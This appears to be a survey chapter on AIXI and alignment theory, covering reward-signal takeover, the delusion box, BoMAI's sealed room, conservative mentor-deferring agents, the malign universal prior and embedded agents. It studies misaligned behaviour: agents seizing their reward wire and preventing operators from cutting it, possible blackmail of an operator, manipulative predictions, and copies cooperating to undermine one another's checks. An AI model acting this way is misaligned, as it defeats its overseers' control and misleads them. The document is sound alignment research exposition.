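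Sloan's evidence for semantic security was that, after small corrections, three definitions of secrecy were satisfied by the same ciphers. The definitions of an optimal agent do not agree in this way. Different definitions are satisfied by different agents, and some are satisfied by every agent.

| standard | which agents meet it, among all computable environments |
|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | every agent |
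| highest Legg–Hutter score | AIXI, if the score uses AIXI's own machine |
| strong asymptotic optimality | no deterministic agent (for computable discounting); Inq, with a bounded horizon |
| weak asymptotic optimality | not AIXI; some exploring agents, depending on the discounting |
| asymptotic optimality in mean | Thompson sampling |

Small changes are unlikely to reconcile these standards. The lever example shows that doing well under a prior and learning quickly which action is best can require different behaviour. Even with the last two standards, neither generally implies the other.

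Part of the difference lies in how the definitions treat prior beliefs. Shannon required a cipher to leave the enemy's probabilities unchanged, whatever they were, so nobody had to decide which ones were reasonable. AIXI is optimal for one prior at a time. An agent that was optimal under every universal prior would be a closer counterpart to perfect secrecy, but Leike and Hutter's results rule out such an agent for finite lifetimes. Limiting the agent's computing power would not remove this problem, so a successor to AIXI would also need either a defensible prior or a restricted class of environments, such as those in which the agent can recover from its mistakes.

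## What AIXI taught alignment researchers, 2011 to 2026

A designer who had a good universal prior and a safe way to explore would still have an agent that maximizes reward. Alignment researchers took up AIXI mainly to ask what such an agent would do. Hutter had imagined that AIXI's makers would control the reward signal and use it to train the agent. Nick Hay, one of his students, pointed out early on that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the signal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Berkeley-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a similar argument.

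### Taking over the reward signal

In AIXI's formula, a reward is a number the agent receives as input, and the agent does not start out knowing what earns it. Genewein and colleagues describe the universal prior as covering computable reward functions as well as computable environments. AIXI therefore has to learn what its operators reward the same way it learns everything else.

Suppose the operators send rewards by pressing a button wired to the agent. The agent could hypothesize that reward depends on the operators' approval or that it depends on the voltage in the wire. The two hypotheses make the same predictions until somebody interferes with the wire. An agent that learns enough about buttons and wires will give weight to the second hypothesis, which is true, and can then look for ways to change the voltage without the operators.

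Suppose AIXI has 1,000 cycles left and its operators give an average reward of 0.6 per cycle, so honest work has an expected total reward of 600. Seizing the reward wire would take 100 cycles without reward and succeed nine times out of ten. Success would bring a reward of 1 in every remaining cycle, and failure would bring nothing. The expected reward from seizing the wire is 0.9 × 900 = 810, so AIXI chooses to seize it. If the operators might later cut the wire, preventing that also increases AIXI's expected reward. An agent that does these things is working exactly as its formula specifies.

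*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) presents a simple model of this problem, in which a "delusion box" sits between the agent and the world. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, which at first changes nothing. In each cycle the agent chooses an ordinary action in the world and a program for the box to run. The program can replace any observation with any other.

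An agent that maximizes reward can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects in a world with a box if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P · r + (1 − P), even if a world without a box would pay the maximum. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

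P > 1/(2 − r).

The agent needs to be two-thirds sure that the box exists if r is 0.5, and 91% sure if r is 0.9. An agent that already receives the maximum has no reason to use the box. This observation later became the basis of a safety proposal.

Ring and Orseau found that changing an agent's goal does not necessarily stop it from using the box, which lets it write its own observations. One of their agents pursues a goal defined by its observations and values that goal half as much for each step of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten steps but the box can fake it in three, the agent uses the box once it thinks the chance that the box will work is above 2^(−7), or about 0.8%. An agent that tries to predict its observations programs the box to show something predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because it learns nothing from observations it has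 written itself.

Ring and Orseau called these results "statements" with "arguments", rather than theorems with proofs. They also assumed that the agent had explored enough to believe the box existed. This assumption may not hold, because Orseau himself had shown that AIXI may stop exploring too soon. With some priors, it would never discover that it could take over its reward. But a designer can hardly rely on that ignorance for safety, especially if the agent is meant to learn about the world.

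*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more recent proof, in which the agent has an explicit option to rewire its reward. Under the best policy, the agent takes this option whenever it can, whatever it believes about the world. This follows almost immediately from the assumption that rewiring yields more than any genuine reward.

One answer is to define the agent's goal over its model of the world instead of its observations. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends this approach, which Bill Hibbard developed in 2012. An agent with the goal of building a bridge then gains nothing by showing itself a picture of a finished one, because its model still contains no bridge. The approach requires an accurate model, but an agent without one has more basic problems. The approach also requires a way to identify the bridge in the model,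 which AIXI does not provide.

### A definition of capability

A cipher that meets Shannon's definition does what its users want, but an agent that meets AIXI's definition gets as much reward as possible, when its users wanted whatever the reward was supposed to stand for. The two goals agree only while the users control the reward signal. Once an agent can take control of that signal, making the agent more like AIXI makes it more capable and less aligned.

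AIXI is in some respects like Shannon's enemy, who also has unlimited computing power and makes the best possible use of what he observes. Cryptographers needed an exact description of the enemy, but they also needed a separate definition of what it means for a cipher to succeed against him. Perfect secrecy was a first definition of that kind. AIXI does not provide one for alignment, and alignment researchers had nothing else comparable.

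Yudkowsky credits AIXI with being the first complete specification of an unbounded agent and the first case in which anyone could point out an alignment failure precisely. Hutter had written down an equation, so everyone could check what it implied, whereas the author of an informal proposal can always reply that critics have misunderstood it.

### Programs for an unlimited computer

MIRI turned this way of working into a method its researchers called unbounded analysis. They asked which problems nobody could solve even with unlimited computing power. They argued that if you cannot write the program even for an imaginary computer of unlimited size, you are confused about the problem itself.

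Alignment researchers' favourite example was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine that was touring America. Poe correctly deduced that a man was hiding inside. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculating machine such as Charles Babbage's follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no move in chess does.

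Shannon answered this in 1950 with a paper on programming a computer to play chess. In principle, a machine can list every possible game and work backwards from the endings to find the best first move. This would take far too long, but it shows what kind of work a chess program has to do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, after programmers had found several more ideas, such as ways to skip lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move.

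Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, proposed to do for intelligent agents what Shannon had done for chess. They wanted to know exactly what problem a system is meant to solve, and exactly why a practical system should be expected to solve it. The first question corresponds fairly closely to a definition in cryptography, and the second to a reduction. They thought researchers could already start on the first question, but that the second had to wait until practical systems existed.

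In 2015 MIRI published a longer defence of the method by Nate Soares. He divided the open problems of AI into those that people can solve in principle but not yet efficiently, and those that nobody can solve even by brute force. He put most AI research in the first group and MIRI's work in the second.

Computer vision was in the first group. If an indestructible box displayed a picture with questions about it and scored the answers, a limited version of AIXI could learn by brute force to get high scores. But if the agent could break the box, its best plan might well be to open it and change the scores.

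Soares's example of the second kind was a machine that makes as much diamond as possible. Diamond is easy to define, as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. If you had a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories, you would still need a program that models the world, predicts the results of each plan, and picks the plan that leads to the most diamond.

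AIXI's method fails at the last step because its hypotheses are programs that it evaluates only by their output. One program might predict every observation correctly by tracking individual atoms, while another might do so with equations that contain nothing resembling an atom. Nobody knows a general procedure for identifying what represents the diamond in each program.

The problem gets worse as the agent learns. It might begin with a model in which atoms are the smallest things, and later replace it with one based on protons, neutrons and electrons, or on quantum fields. Its goal has to keep referring to the same stuff when the model changes. Soares and Fallenstein called this the ontology identification problem. A reward signal avoids it, because the designer can specify which input carries the reward, but then the agent maximizes that input instead of the amount of diamond.

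The example shows that "reliably pursues what its makers intend" was hard to define even for an intention that fits in one sentence. Shannon didn't have this difficulty because he could define secrecy using only the enemy's probabilities for each message, whatever the messages were about.

### Two papers by Shannon

MIRI's researchers compared AIXI with Shannon's 1950 chess paper, not his 1949 secrecy paper. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter made the same comparison in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), writing that one cannot conceive of the game-playing program AlphaZero before minimax, the rule behind exhaustive search. They also cited Shannon's information theory, but as a way to measure how much an agent learns.

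Alignment researchers also borrowed from cryptography the habit of presuming that every design is flawed until it has survived determined attacks, and the preference for schemes simple enough to analyse mathematically. But none of these writers presents AIXI as the counterpart of perfect secrecy. That comparison is a reconstruction, and the prediction drawn from it, that a bounded definition will follow, should not be attributed to MIRI or to Hutter.

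The difference matters because chess never got a counterpart to semantic security. No theorem guarantees that Deep Blue's moves were close to perfect. People accepted it as a success because it won, and it could lose any number of practice games without harm. The chess comparison supports the claim that an impractical ideal can help people find practical methods, but it does not show that those methods will come with a guarantee, which the secrecy comparison implies and safety may require.

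### An agent in a sealed room

Some researchers tried to redesign the ideal agent to be safe. In BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter kept the reward signal but tried to ensure that controlling the outside world would not help the agent get reward.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The two exchange text, and the operator enters the rewards. BoMAI tries to maximize only the reward for the current episode. The episode ends before the operator can open the door, and any remaining steps get a reward of zero. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through an operator who leaves the room, and by then it can get no more reward for that episode.

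In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, so that BoMAI can learn without doing risky exploration itself. The probability that the mentor controls an episode is proportional to the information BoMAI expects to gain from it. Cohen and colleagues proved that this probability falls to zero, and that BoMAI eventually earns at least about as much reward per episode as the mentor would. The proof assumes that the true world and the mentor's true behaviour are among BoMAI's hypotheses.

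The sealed room is not enough by itself. The operator types a reward, and the computer stores it in memory. BoMAI might conclude that the number in memory counts, rather than the one the operator typed, and that a deceived operator could later have somebody change it. As long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits the evidence as well as the harmless one, that the typed number counts.

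Cohen and colleagues therefore changed the prior. The new prior multiplies a hypothesis's weight by β, a number below one, for each unit of memory required to calculate what happens during an episode. Calculations between episodes carry no penalty. Under the harmless hypothesis, events outside can be calculated after the door opens. The dangerous hypothesis uses those events to calculate the reward, so it should require more memory during the episode. With β = ½, an extra 50 units would reduce its weight by a factor of about 10^15, and evidence that fits both hypotheses equally well could not reverse that reduction.

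The safety theorem for BoMAI assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that links reward to the outside world in this way needs more memory than the true model. Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches zero.

This assumption serves the same purpose as a hardness assumption in cryptography, but it is much less exact. Factoring is a mathematical problem, whereas this assumption refers to features of the real world, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge would be an enormous project to define precisely. Their empirical support is indirect. Among successful programs on a public set of learning tasks, memory use grew with the size of the environment.

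The theorem also doesn't cover how BoMAI behaves before it has learned enough, or guarantee that its answers will be useful. BoMAI is rewarded for convincing the operator, so its answers need to be correct only as far as the operator can tell. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking it in later episodes to criticize its earlier proposals. They also consider whether it might blackmail the operator, but argue that the operator could defeat any threat by doing nothing after leaving.

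### Agents that avoid what has never happened

BoMAI's safety depends on its room. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) looked for an agent that could act outside such a room without causing disasters its designers had not thought of. Their agent takes its most probable hypotheses, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case under those hypotheses.

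Suppose three hypotheses have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A familiar action is worth 0.7 under all of them. A new action is worth 1 under the first two and 0 under the third. With β = 0.8, the agent considers only the first two hypotheses and takes the new action. With β = 0.95, it considers all three, so the new action's worst case is 0 and the agent takes the familiar action.

The agent lets a mentor act in its place when the mentor might do much better, or when every action has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

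Their safety theorem concerns any event E that a program can recognize from the agent's history within set limits on time and memory. For every true world μ there is another, μ_E, that behaves identically until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, all evidence fits both equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its initial value c. If β is high enough, μ_E is always among the hypotheses the agent considers, and any action that would cause E has a worst case of zero. The agent either does something else or defers to the mentor. The probability that it never causes E for the first time is at least

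1 − (1 − β)/(c · w),

where w is the agent's initial probability for the true world.

This is the same kind of punishing world that Leike and Hutter used to show how badly AIXI can behave, except that it enforces caution instead of a pointless habit. The designers do not have to list the disasters or even know what they are, but they do need a very high β and a mentor who would not cause a disaster. If w is one half and c is 2^(−20), a failure probability below 1% requires 1 − β to be about five billionths or less.

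*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives a simpler way to produce such caution. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. After long experience of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from change and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. With L = 1,000, a 0.3% chance of receiving −1,000 forever is enough to bring in the mentor, because the expected value is then at most 0.997 − 3, or about −2.

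The guarantee depends on how hard an event is to describe. If K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognizes E, and

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a constant C, then the agent never causes E until a mentor has done so. This holds with certainty, and it does not depend on how complicated the environment is. Mentors also take over at random, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them. In the long run it does about as well as the best mentor or better, except in a shrinking fraction of steps.

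But each extra bit in a disaster's description doubles the required L. A 100-bit description requires an L of at least about 10^30, even if C is zero. Ebtekar and Cohen's upper limit on how often a mentor must step in for safety also grows in proportion to L. If the agent discounts rewards by 5% per step and the true world takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit is about 10^34 steps. The true number may be far lower, but the theorem does not rule out an agent that defers to its mentors for as long as it runs. Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments will have to show whether the trade-off is tolerable.

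Real disasters may have long descriptions. A short program can recognize "the agent sent the message X", but recognizing every sequence of actions that would cause an epidemic probably requires encoding a great deal of biology. The designers need not write this program, but its length still determines how large L has to be. The agent also treats good and bad novelties alike, so it may avoid an achievement that is simple to describe but beyond any mentor's ability. It might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who took over later might be unable to stop that successor.

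These theorems come closer to defining safe behaviour than anything in AIXI itself. Their assumptions are explicit, and Cohen and Hutter's theorem even limits the computing power needed to recognize a disaster. But none of the agents is practical, and the theorems count an agent as safe if it does nothing the mentor has not already done, whether or not the mentor's behaviour is what anyone wants.

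### Manipulative hypotheses

Cohen, Hutter and Ebtekar found a good use for imaginary punishing worlds. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that the universal prior may also contain hypotheses containing agents that try to manipulate whoever relies on the prior. Mark Xu set out the argument in detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

The universal prior penalizes a program's length but not its running time, so a short program that simulates an entire universe for billions of years gets a high weight. Some such universes would contain intelligent beings, who might discover that their physics is simple and infer that somebody in another universe could be using a prior that includes their universe as a hypothesis. They could control whatever part of their universe serves as the program's output, using it to make accurate predictions for a long time and then a false prediction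 that serves their purposes when an important decision depends on it.

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then lies can consist of only simple physics and a rule for reading the output. The beings that evolve inside it decide what to do, so nobody has to write the lie into the program. This is Xu's reply to the objection that such a program must be longer than one that only predicts correctly. Xu guesses that it might take 10 to 1,000 bytes, whereas singling out one important decision in our world might take a million bytes.

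The beings could also concentrate on predictors they can influence. Xu guesses that they would care about between one in a million and one in a billion of the universes they might predict, and about one decision in a thousand. Together, these restrictions would give an advantage of 30 to 40 bits over a hypothesis that treats all universes and decisions alike. The conclusion depends heavily on these guesses.

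Solomonoff's error bound offers only partial protection, because it does not limit when the errors occur. A manipulative hypothesis loses most of its weight after a confident false prediction, but one false prediction may be enough if someone acts on it.

In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist objects that the universal prior is uncomputable. Beings inside a computable universe could neither use it nor exactly simulate someone who does, so it is unclear how they would find their targets. They might manage with approximations, but defenders of the argument would then have to show that approximations are good enough.

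Cole Wyeth was also sceptical, but partly changed his mind in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). Solomonoff's method does not assume that the predictor is part of the world it predicts, so it gives no special weight to data coming from a computer on an inhabited planet rather than, say, the inside of a star. Beings who simulate our world to influence decisions would choose such computers, so the hypothesis that they produce the data needs little extra information to specify the location.

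Wyeth still lists many conditions that such a universe would have to meet. It must be simple, produce intelligent life quickly, and have enough computing power to run many simulations. Its inhabitants must also care about influencing other universes. He guesses that the prior is probably not malign "in practice" and is unsure whether the question matters for alignment.

A limit on running time would exclude most simulated universes, but one participant in the discussion of Wyeth's article pointed out that it would usually exclude our own as well. The remaining programs would be shortcuts that happen to predict well, and some might be learning systems with goals of their own. Bounding the universal prior would therefore change the problem but might not remove it.

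### Results that nobody can test by running them

Nobody can settle the argument about the malign prior by running Solomonoff's method. Critics raised the same objection to unbounded analysis in general. Running a program tends to expose its mistakes, but a symbol in a formal argument can hide a gap. For example, someone could define perfect chess by writing G for the goodness of a move without saying how to calculate G.

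In the discussion of MIRI's 2015 article, Jacob Cannell argued that machine learning resembles computer graphics, where engineers combine approximations and test them instead of proving theorems. He added that assuming unlimited computing power might direct attention to the wrong problem. To simulate an infinite universe, for example, the practical solution is to calculate only what an observer can see, so extra computing power is irrelevant. Another participant applied this to the diamond machine, arguing that AIXI looks for one true model of the world, but a limited system would use several at different levels of detail. The useful question would then be how to keep the concept of diamond consistent across them.

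Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for exact solutions and would happily accept a statistical answer. He compared the situation to the expert systems of the 1970s, which relied on large collections of improvised rules. Their builders could have concluded that the world was too messy for theory, but Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, which replaced many of the rules. Cannell answered that graphical models had done this in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks had finally begun to replace expert systems nearly everywhere.

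Soares also predicted that a future programmer who knew how to build general AI would be able to explain how it forms its models of the world. Developers of the leading systems in 2026 can explain how they train a network, but only partly how it represents the world. Cannell's view has held up better as a forecast of how people would build capable AI. Rewards also play a smaller part than AIXI might suggest. Wyeth and Hutter note that developers now train frontier systems primarily to predict text, although reinforcement learning remains important.

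MIRI's case was mainly about safety, however, and testing for safety has a weakness that better engineering does not remove. Soares described a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. One resulting circuit did not oscillate by itself. It used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A simulated board without radio waves would not have revealed this solution. Tests show how a system behaves under the conditions the testers thought to include, and a capable system may make use of conditions they left out.

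This is a good argument for wanting theory, but it does not show that the theory should be about unlimited agents. In 2024 MIRI announced that it would start putting policy and public communication ahead of research, because it considered alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time. Others continued the work, and in 2026 researchers met at Carnegie Mellon University for an Agent Foundations conference.

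## Ideal agents that are part of their world, 2015 to 2026

AIXI's only connections to the world are one channel for sending actions and another for receiving observations and rewards. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen. Nothing in the game can change how the player thinks. A real AI system runs on a computer inside the world it acts on, where people and other programs can damage, alter or copy it. Researchers call an agent that is part of its world an embedded agent.

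### What AIXI cannot represent

Suppose a robot has 100 cycles left, and in each it can take an action that earns a reward of 1 or one that earns nothing. Before it starts, it can collect a bonus of 2 by reaching into a strong magnetic field, which will scramble its program so that it acts at random from then on. Staying out is worth 100, while reaching in is worth 2 + 50 = 52 on average. But AIXI's formula values each option as if the agent will take the best action at every future step. An AIXI that knew exactly how the world responds to each action would therefore value reaching in at 102 and reach in.

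This is a version of the anvil problem, named after an agent that drops an anvil on its own computer because it doesn't represent the computer as the thing that chooses its actions. AIXI considers programs in which its commands stop working after an accident, and those might make it careful. But they misdescribe what happens to the robot, and an agent can't test which description is right if the test destroys it.

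AIXI also has no accurate hypothesis about a world that contains AIXI. Its hypotheses are all programs, and no program can compute AIXI's actions. As Genewein and colleagues note, AIXI therefore cannot consider itself or another AIXI as part of the environment. Solomonoff's error bound covers only sources that a program can simulate, so it gives no guarantee of how well AIXI would predict another AIXI.

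Unlimited computing power does not by itself let two agents predict each other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with access to each other's source code. If each runs the other to see what it will do, neither program ever finishes. No other method would let both predict correctly, because whichever player foresaw a loss would switch. A device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs would not help, because it can predict those programs but not, in general, programs that use the same device.

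### Removing the wall directly

The most obvious repair is to apply Solomonoff's predictor to the whole history, including actions, and to choose actions using its forecasts. Researchers had usually assumed that this fails, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis of it. They named the resulting agent joint AIXI and tested it in one of the simplest possible environments, where each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action just taken.

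A 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane implies that joint AIXI's predictor may never learn this rule. They constructed a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, yet the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives to the correct even bit does not converge to one. The construction uses the predictor's own forecasts to choose odd bits that cause this failure, so no program can generate the sequence and the usual error bound does not apply. If the odd bits are the agent's actions, the probability that joint AIXI's predictor gives to the whole run of rewards falls to zero.

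The predictor assigns some probability to the sequence ending. Solomonoff's rescaling of the probabilities removes this possibility, and Wyeth and Hutter showed that the rescaled predictor learns every deterministic environment that keeps responding. They doubt that the same holds for environments with randomness, but the question is open. They also note that their negative result assumes the worst possible actions. Joint AIXI might never choose those, so it may still learn well in practice.

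### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

A more thorough repair changes what the hypotheses can compute. An oracle, in computability theory, is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it could not calculate. Fallenstein and colleagues defined an oracle O that takes a program M, which may toss coins and may consult O itself, and a probability p. For any M that is certain to stop and output 0 or 1:

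- if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O answers 1;
- if M outputs 1 with probability less than p, O answers 0;
- if the probability is exactly p, O may answer at random.

Such an oracle is called reflective. The obvious threat to it is a program that queries the oracle about its own output and then does the opposite. Suppose M queries O on whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0. If q is the probability that O answers 1, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were above ½, M would output 1 less than half the time, so O would always have to answer 0, and q would be 0. If q were below ½, O would always have to answer 1, and q would be 1. Only q = ½ is consistent, because M then outputs 1 exactly half the time, the one case in which the oracle may answer at random.

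The oracle still gives useful information about M. If asked whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.4, it must answer 1. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle is consistent in this way for all programs and all thresholds at once.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. If the expected utility is 0.9 for action 1 and 0.5 for action 0, the agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.9 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.7 and asks the oracle whether that probability exceeds one half. The oracle's answer, 1 for yes or 0 for no, is the better action. The utilities may depend on other agents who are asking the same oracle about this one. In matching pennies, the only consistent answers make both players choose heads half the time.

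Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents sharing a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. They also proved that every equilibrium of such a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. If two drivers must both keep left or both keep right, for example, the oracle determines which side they choose. This makes coordination much easier for these agents than for real systems from different developers, which share no such oracle and have to coordinate some other way.

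### What the oracle costs and what it repairs

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gave a procedure for finding a reflective oracle, which the original existence proof had not done. The procedure lists all possible questions, and at stage k it gives provisional answers to the first k of them. It then runs the programs concerned for k steps and checks that the answers fit the results. If it can't extend the answers consistently, it revises earlier ones. Every answer eventually settles, so the oracle is limit-computable, but not computable.

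An AIXI whose hypotheses can use the oracle is also limit-computable, even when its actions must be exactly optimal. The original AIXI is not, partly because of exact ties between actions. A reflective oracle breaks these ties at random, and either choice is optimal. Wyeth and Hutter call this version, reflective AIXI, an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agents.

The oracle also fixes the failure of joint AIXI. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026), the predictor faces a sequence in which a rule governs only some of the bits and the others can be anything. The proof builds a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and copies the predictor's own forecasts elsewhere. Solomonoff's original class of hypotheses generally cannot include one that consults the predictor in this way, but the reflective class can. The predictor therefore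 does at most slightly worse than this hypothesis, and since the two differ only where the rule applies, the predictor must learn the rule.

Kusum proves that the expected total squared error on the governed bits is at most

½ · ln 2 · (K(rule) + C),

where C is a constant. For a 100-bit rule this is about 35, plus the constant's share. Solomonoff's bound has the same form, but it depends on the length of a description of the whole source, and here only the rule has to be simple. The result also covers rules that give probabilities, or only a range of probabilities, for the next bit.

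### What such agents learn about one another

Game theorists say that a player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to what the other players will actually do, a condition that is much harder to meet than it looks. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players who meet it, and who know which game they are repeating, eventually play something very close to a Nash equilibrium.

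Leike and colleagues give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only opponents who cooperate until a fixed round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. The best reply to such beliefs is another strategy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. But if they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer among the strategies they consider. Adding that reply changes their beliefs, which may change the best reply again.

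The reflective oracle provides a list of strategies that includes every computable one, as well as the optimal strategy of any Bayesian agent whose prior covers the list and meets a mild computability condition. Such an agent can therefore learn to predict an opponent as powerful as itself.

Players who predict each other accurately may still play badly if they don't know the game. In matching pennies, suppose one player repeats heads, heads, tails while the other always plays heads. The first wins two rounds in three but could win them all by always playing heads. The second could win them all by playing the opposite of the first player's pattern. Leike and colleagues showed that both may continue this way forever if each has a dogmatic prior that enforces its habit. If both use Thompson sampling instead, the probability that each is playing almost a best reply approaches one, but Thompson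 sampling can also lead them into traps.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, works out the construction more fully, for games the players know and for games they have to learn.

### Agents that predict themselves

The oracle lets an agent represent others like itself. But reflective AIXI still assumes it will always choose the best action later, so it would still reach into the magnetic field. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops this assumption. It has beliefs about which policy it is running as well as about its environment. In each cycle, it predicts its own later actions and takes the action that looks best given those predictions.

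This is only one step of planning, but the steps accumulate. Once the agent has learned that it plans one step ahead, its forecast of its own behaviour includes that step, so planning one step beyond the forecast amounts to planning two. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI's performance under certain assumptions. One assumption is that the agent's real policy is among those it considers. They did not show that this holds for any particular set of policies, but two papers from 2025 used reflective oracles to supply such a set. Another assumption is that relying on self-prediction reduces performance only slightly more after an unusual action than after a typical one. Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google reported in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that mixtures of Solomonoff's kind fail to meet this assumption.

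Self-AIXI can at least represent a future in which it acts at random after touching the field. But it updates its beliefs about its policy only from its own actions, and its beliefs about the environment only from its observations, so watching the field scramble ten other robots would not teach it that the field would scramble its own program.

The Google researchers remove this separation. Each of their hypotheses is a "universe" that assigns probabilities to the agent's actions and observations together, and the agent updates its beliefs on both. A universe in which the field scrambles every robot is simpler than one in which it scrambles every robot but this one, so the agent can learn from the others' accidents. The researchers see a similarity between this agent and current AI agents built on language models, which also predict their own actions and the results in a single sequence.

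*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that if an agent assigns the true universe a positive probability, its predictions about itself and the world converge to the truth. The true universe, which includes the agent, must therefore be among the agent's hypotheses. The paper ensures this with either reflective oracles or a new construction, the reflective universal inductor, a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that can use the predictor itself.

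However, their strongest planner, the "embedded best response", loses part of the benefit because it considers every policy the agent might follow and ignores the agent's prediction of what it will actually do. It would therefore make AIXI's mistake in the magnet example. A version that plans one step ahead and then relies on its self-prediction could avoid the field, but its convergence to optimal planning depends on the assumption that Solomonoff's mixtures fail to meet. Having the agent plan further and further ahead removes the need for that assumption, but also makes the agent rely less on its self-prediction.

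### Cooperation between copies

An agent that updates on its own actions may learn about other agents from what it does. Suppose two copies of an AI system play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Standard game theory recommends defecting, which earns one more whatever the other copy does. But an agent that updates on its own actions and is certain its opponent is an exact copy expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

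*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also works through a case in which the copies don't know they are copies. They play repeatedly but care only about the current round, so neither fears retaliation. Each starts by assigning probability α to its opponent being identical to it, and the remaining probability to the opponent being drawn independently from a wide range of strategies. Cooperating gains 1 against a copy and loses 1 against an independent opponent, so the agent cooperates once it thinks its opponent is more likely to be a copy.

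The copies follow the same rule and always make the same move, and each matching move is evidence that they are identical. With α at 20%, the game might go as follows.

| rounds of mutual defection so far | weight of independent strategies that would have defected throughout | probability that the opponent is a copy | next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | defect |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | defect |
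| 2 | 30% | 45% | defect |
| 3 | 20% | 56% | cooperate |

From then on, both cooperate. But if at least 25% of the weight belongs to strategies that always answer defection with defection, the probability that the other agent is a copy never exceeds one half, and both defect forever. The outcome therefore depends on the prior, and the researchers argue that a preference for simple hypotheses favours cooperation, because describing two identical agents takes about half as many bits as describing two different ones of similar complexity.

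The reasoning is also controversial. It follows evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it indicates. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes, and one copy's choice does not cause the other's. Cooperation also benefits the copies, which may not be what their operators want. If one copy of a system does a task and another checks the work, their cooperation could undermine the check.

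The general theorems are weaker than the example may suggest. They guarantee convergence to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. When the agents also have to learn what earns reward, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that any set of deterministic policies forms such an equilibrium under some beliefs. Making the agent part of its world therefore does nothing to solve the problem of dogmatic priors.

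### Corrections to an unbounded definition

All of these agents have unlimited computing power, and even the limit-computable ones have no deadline for settling on an action. Wyeth and Hutter call this the main, serious limitation of reflective AIXI, and say it leaves unclear how the agent would treat its own improvement. A faster processor wouldn't help an agent that can already compute without limit, but more computing power may be among the most useful things a real system could acquire.

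Wyeth and Hutter also discuss a more radical model by Orseau and Ring, in which the agent is only a collection of bits in the computation that runs the universe. The model seems to capture every aspect of being embedded, but it assumes so little that Wyeth and Hutter doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence. They leave aside proposals that depart further from AIXI, such as infra-Bayesian physicalism.

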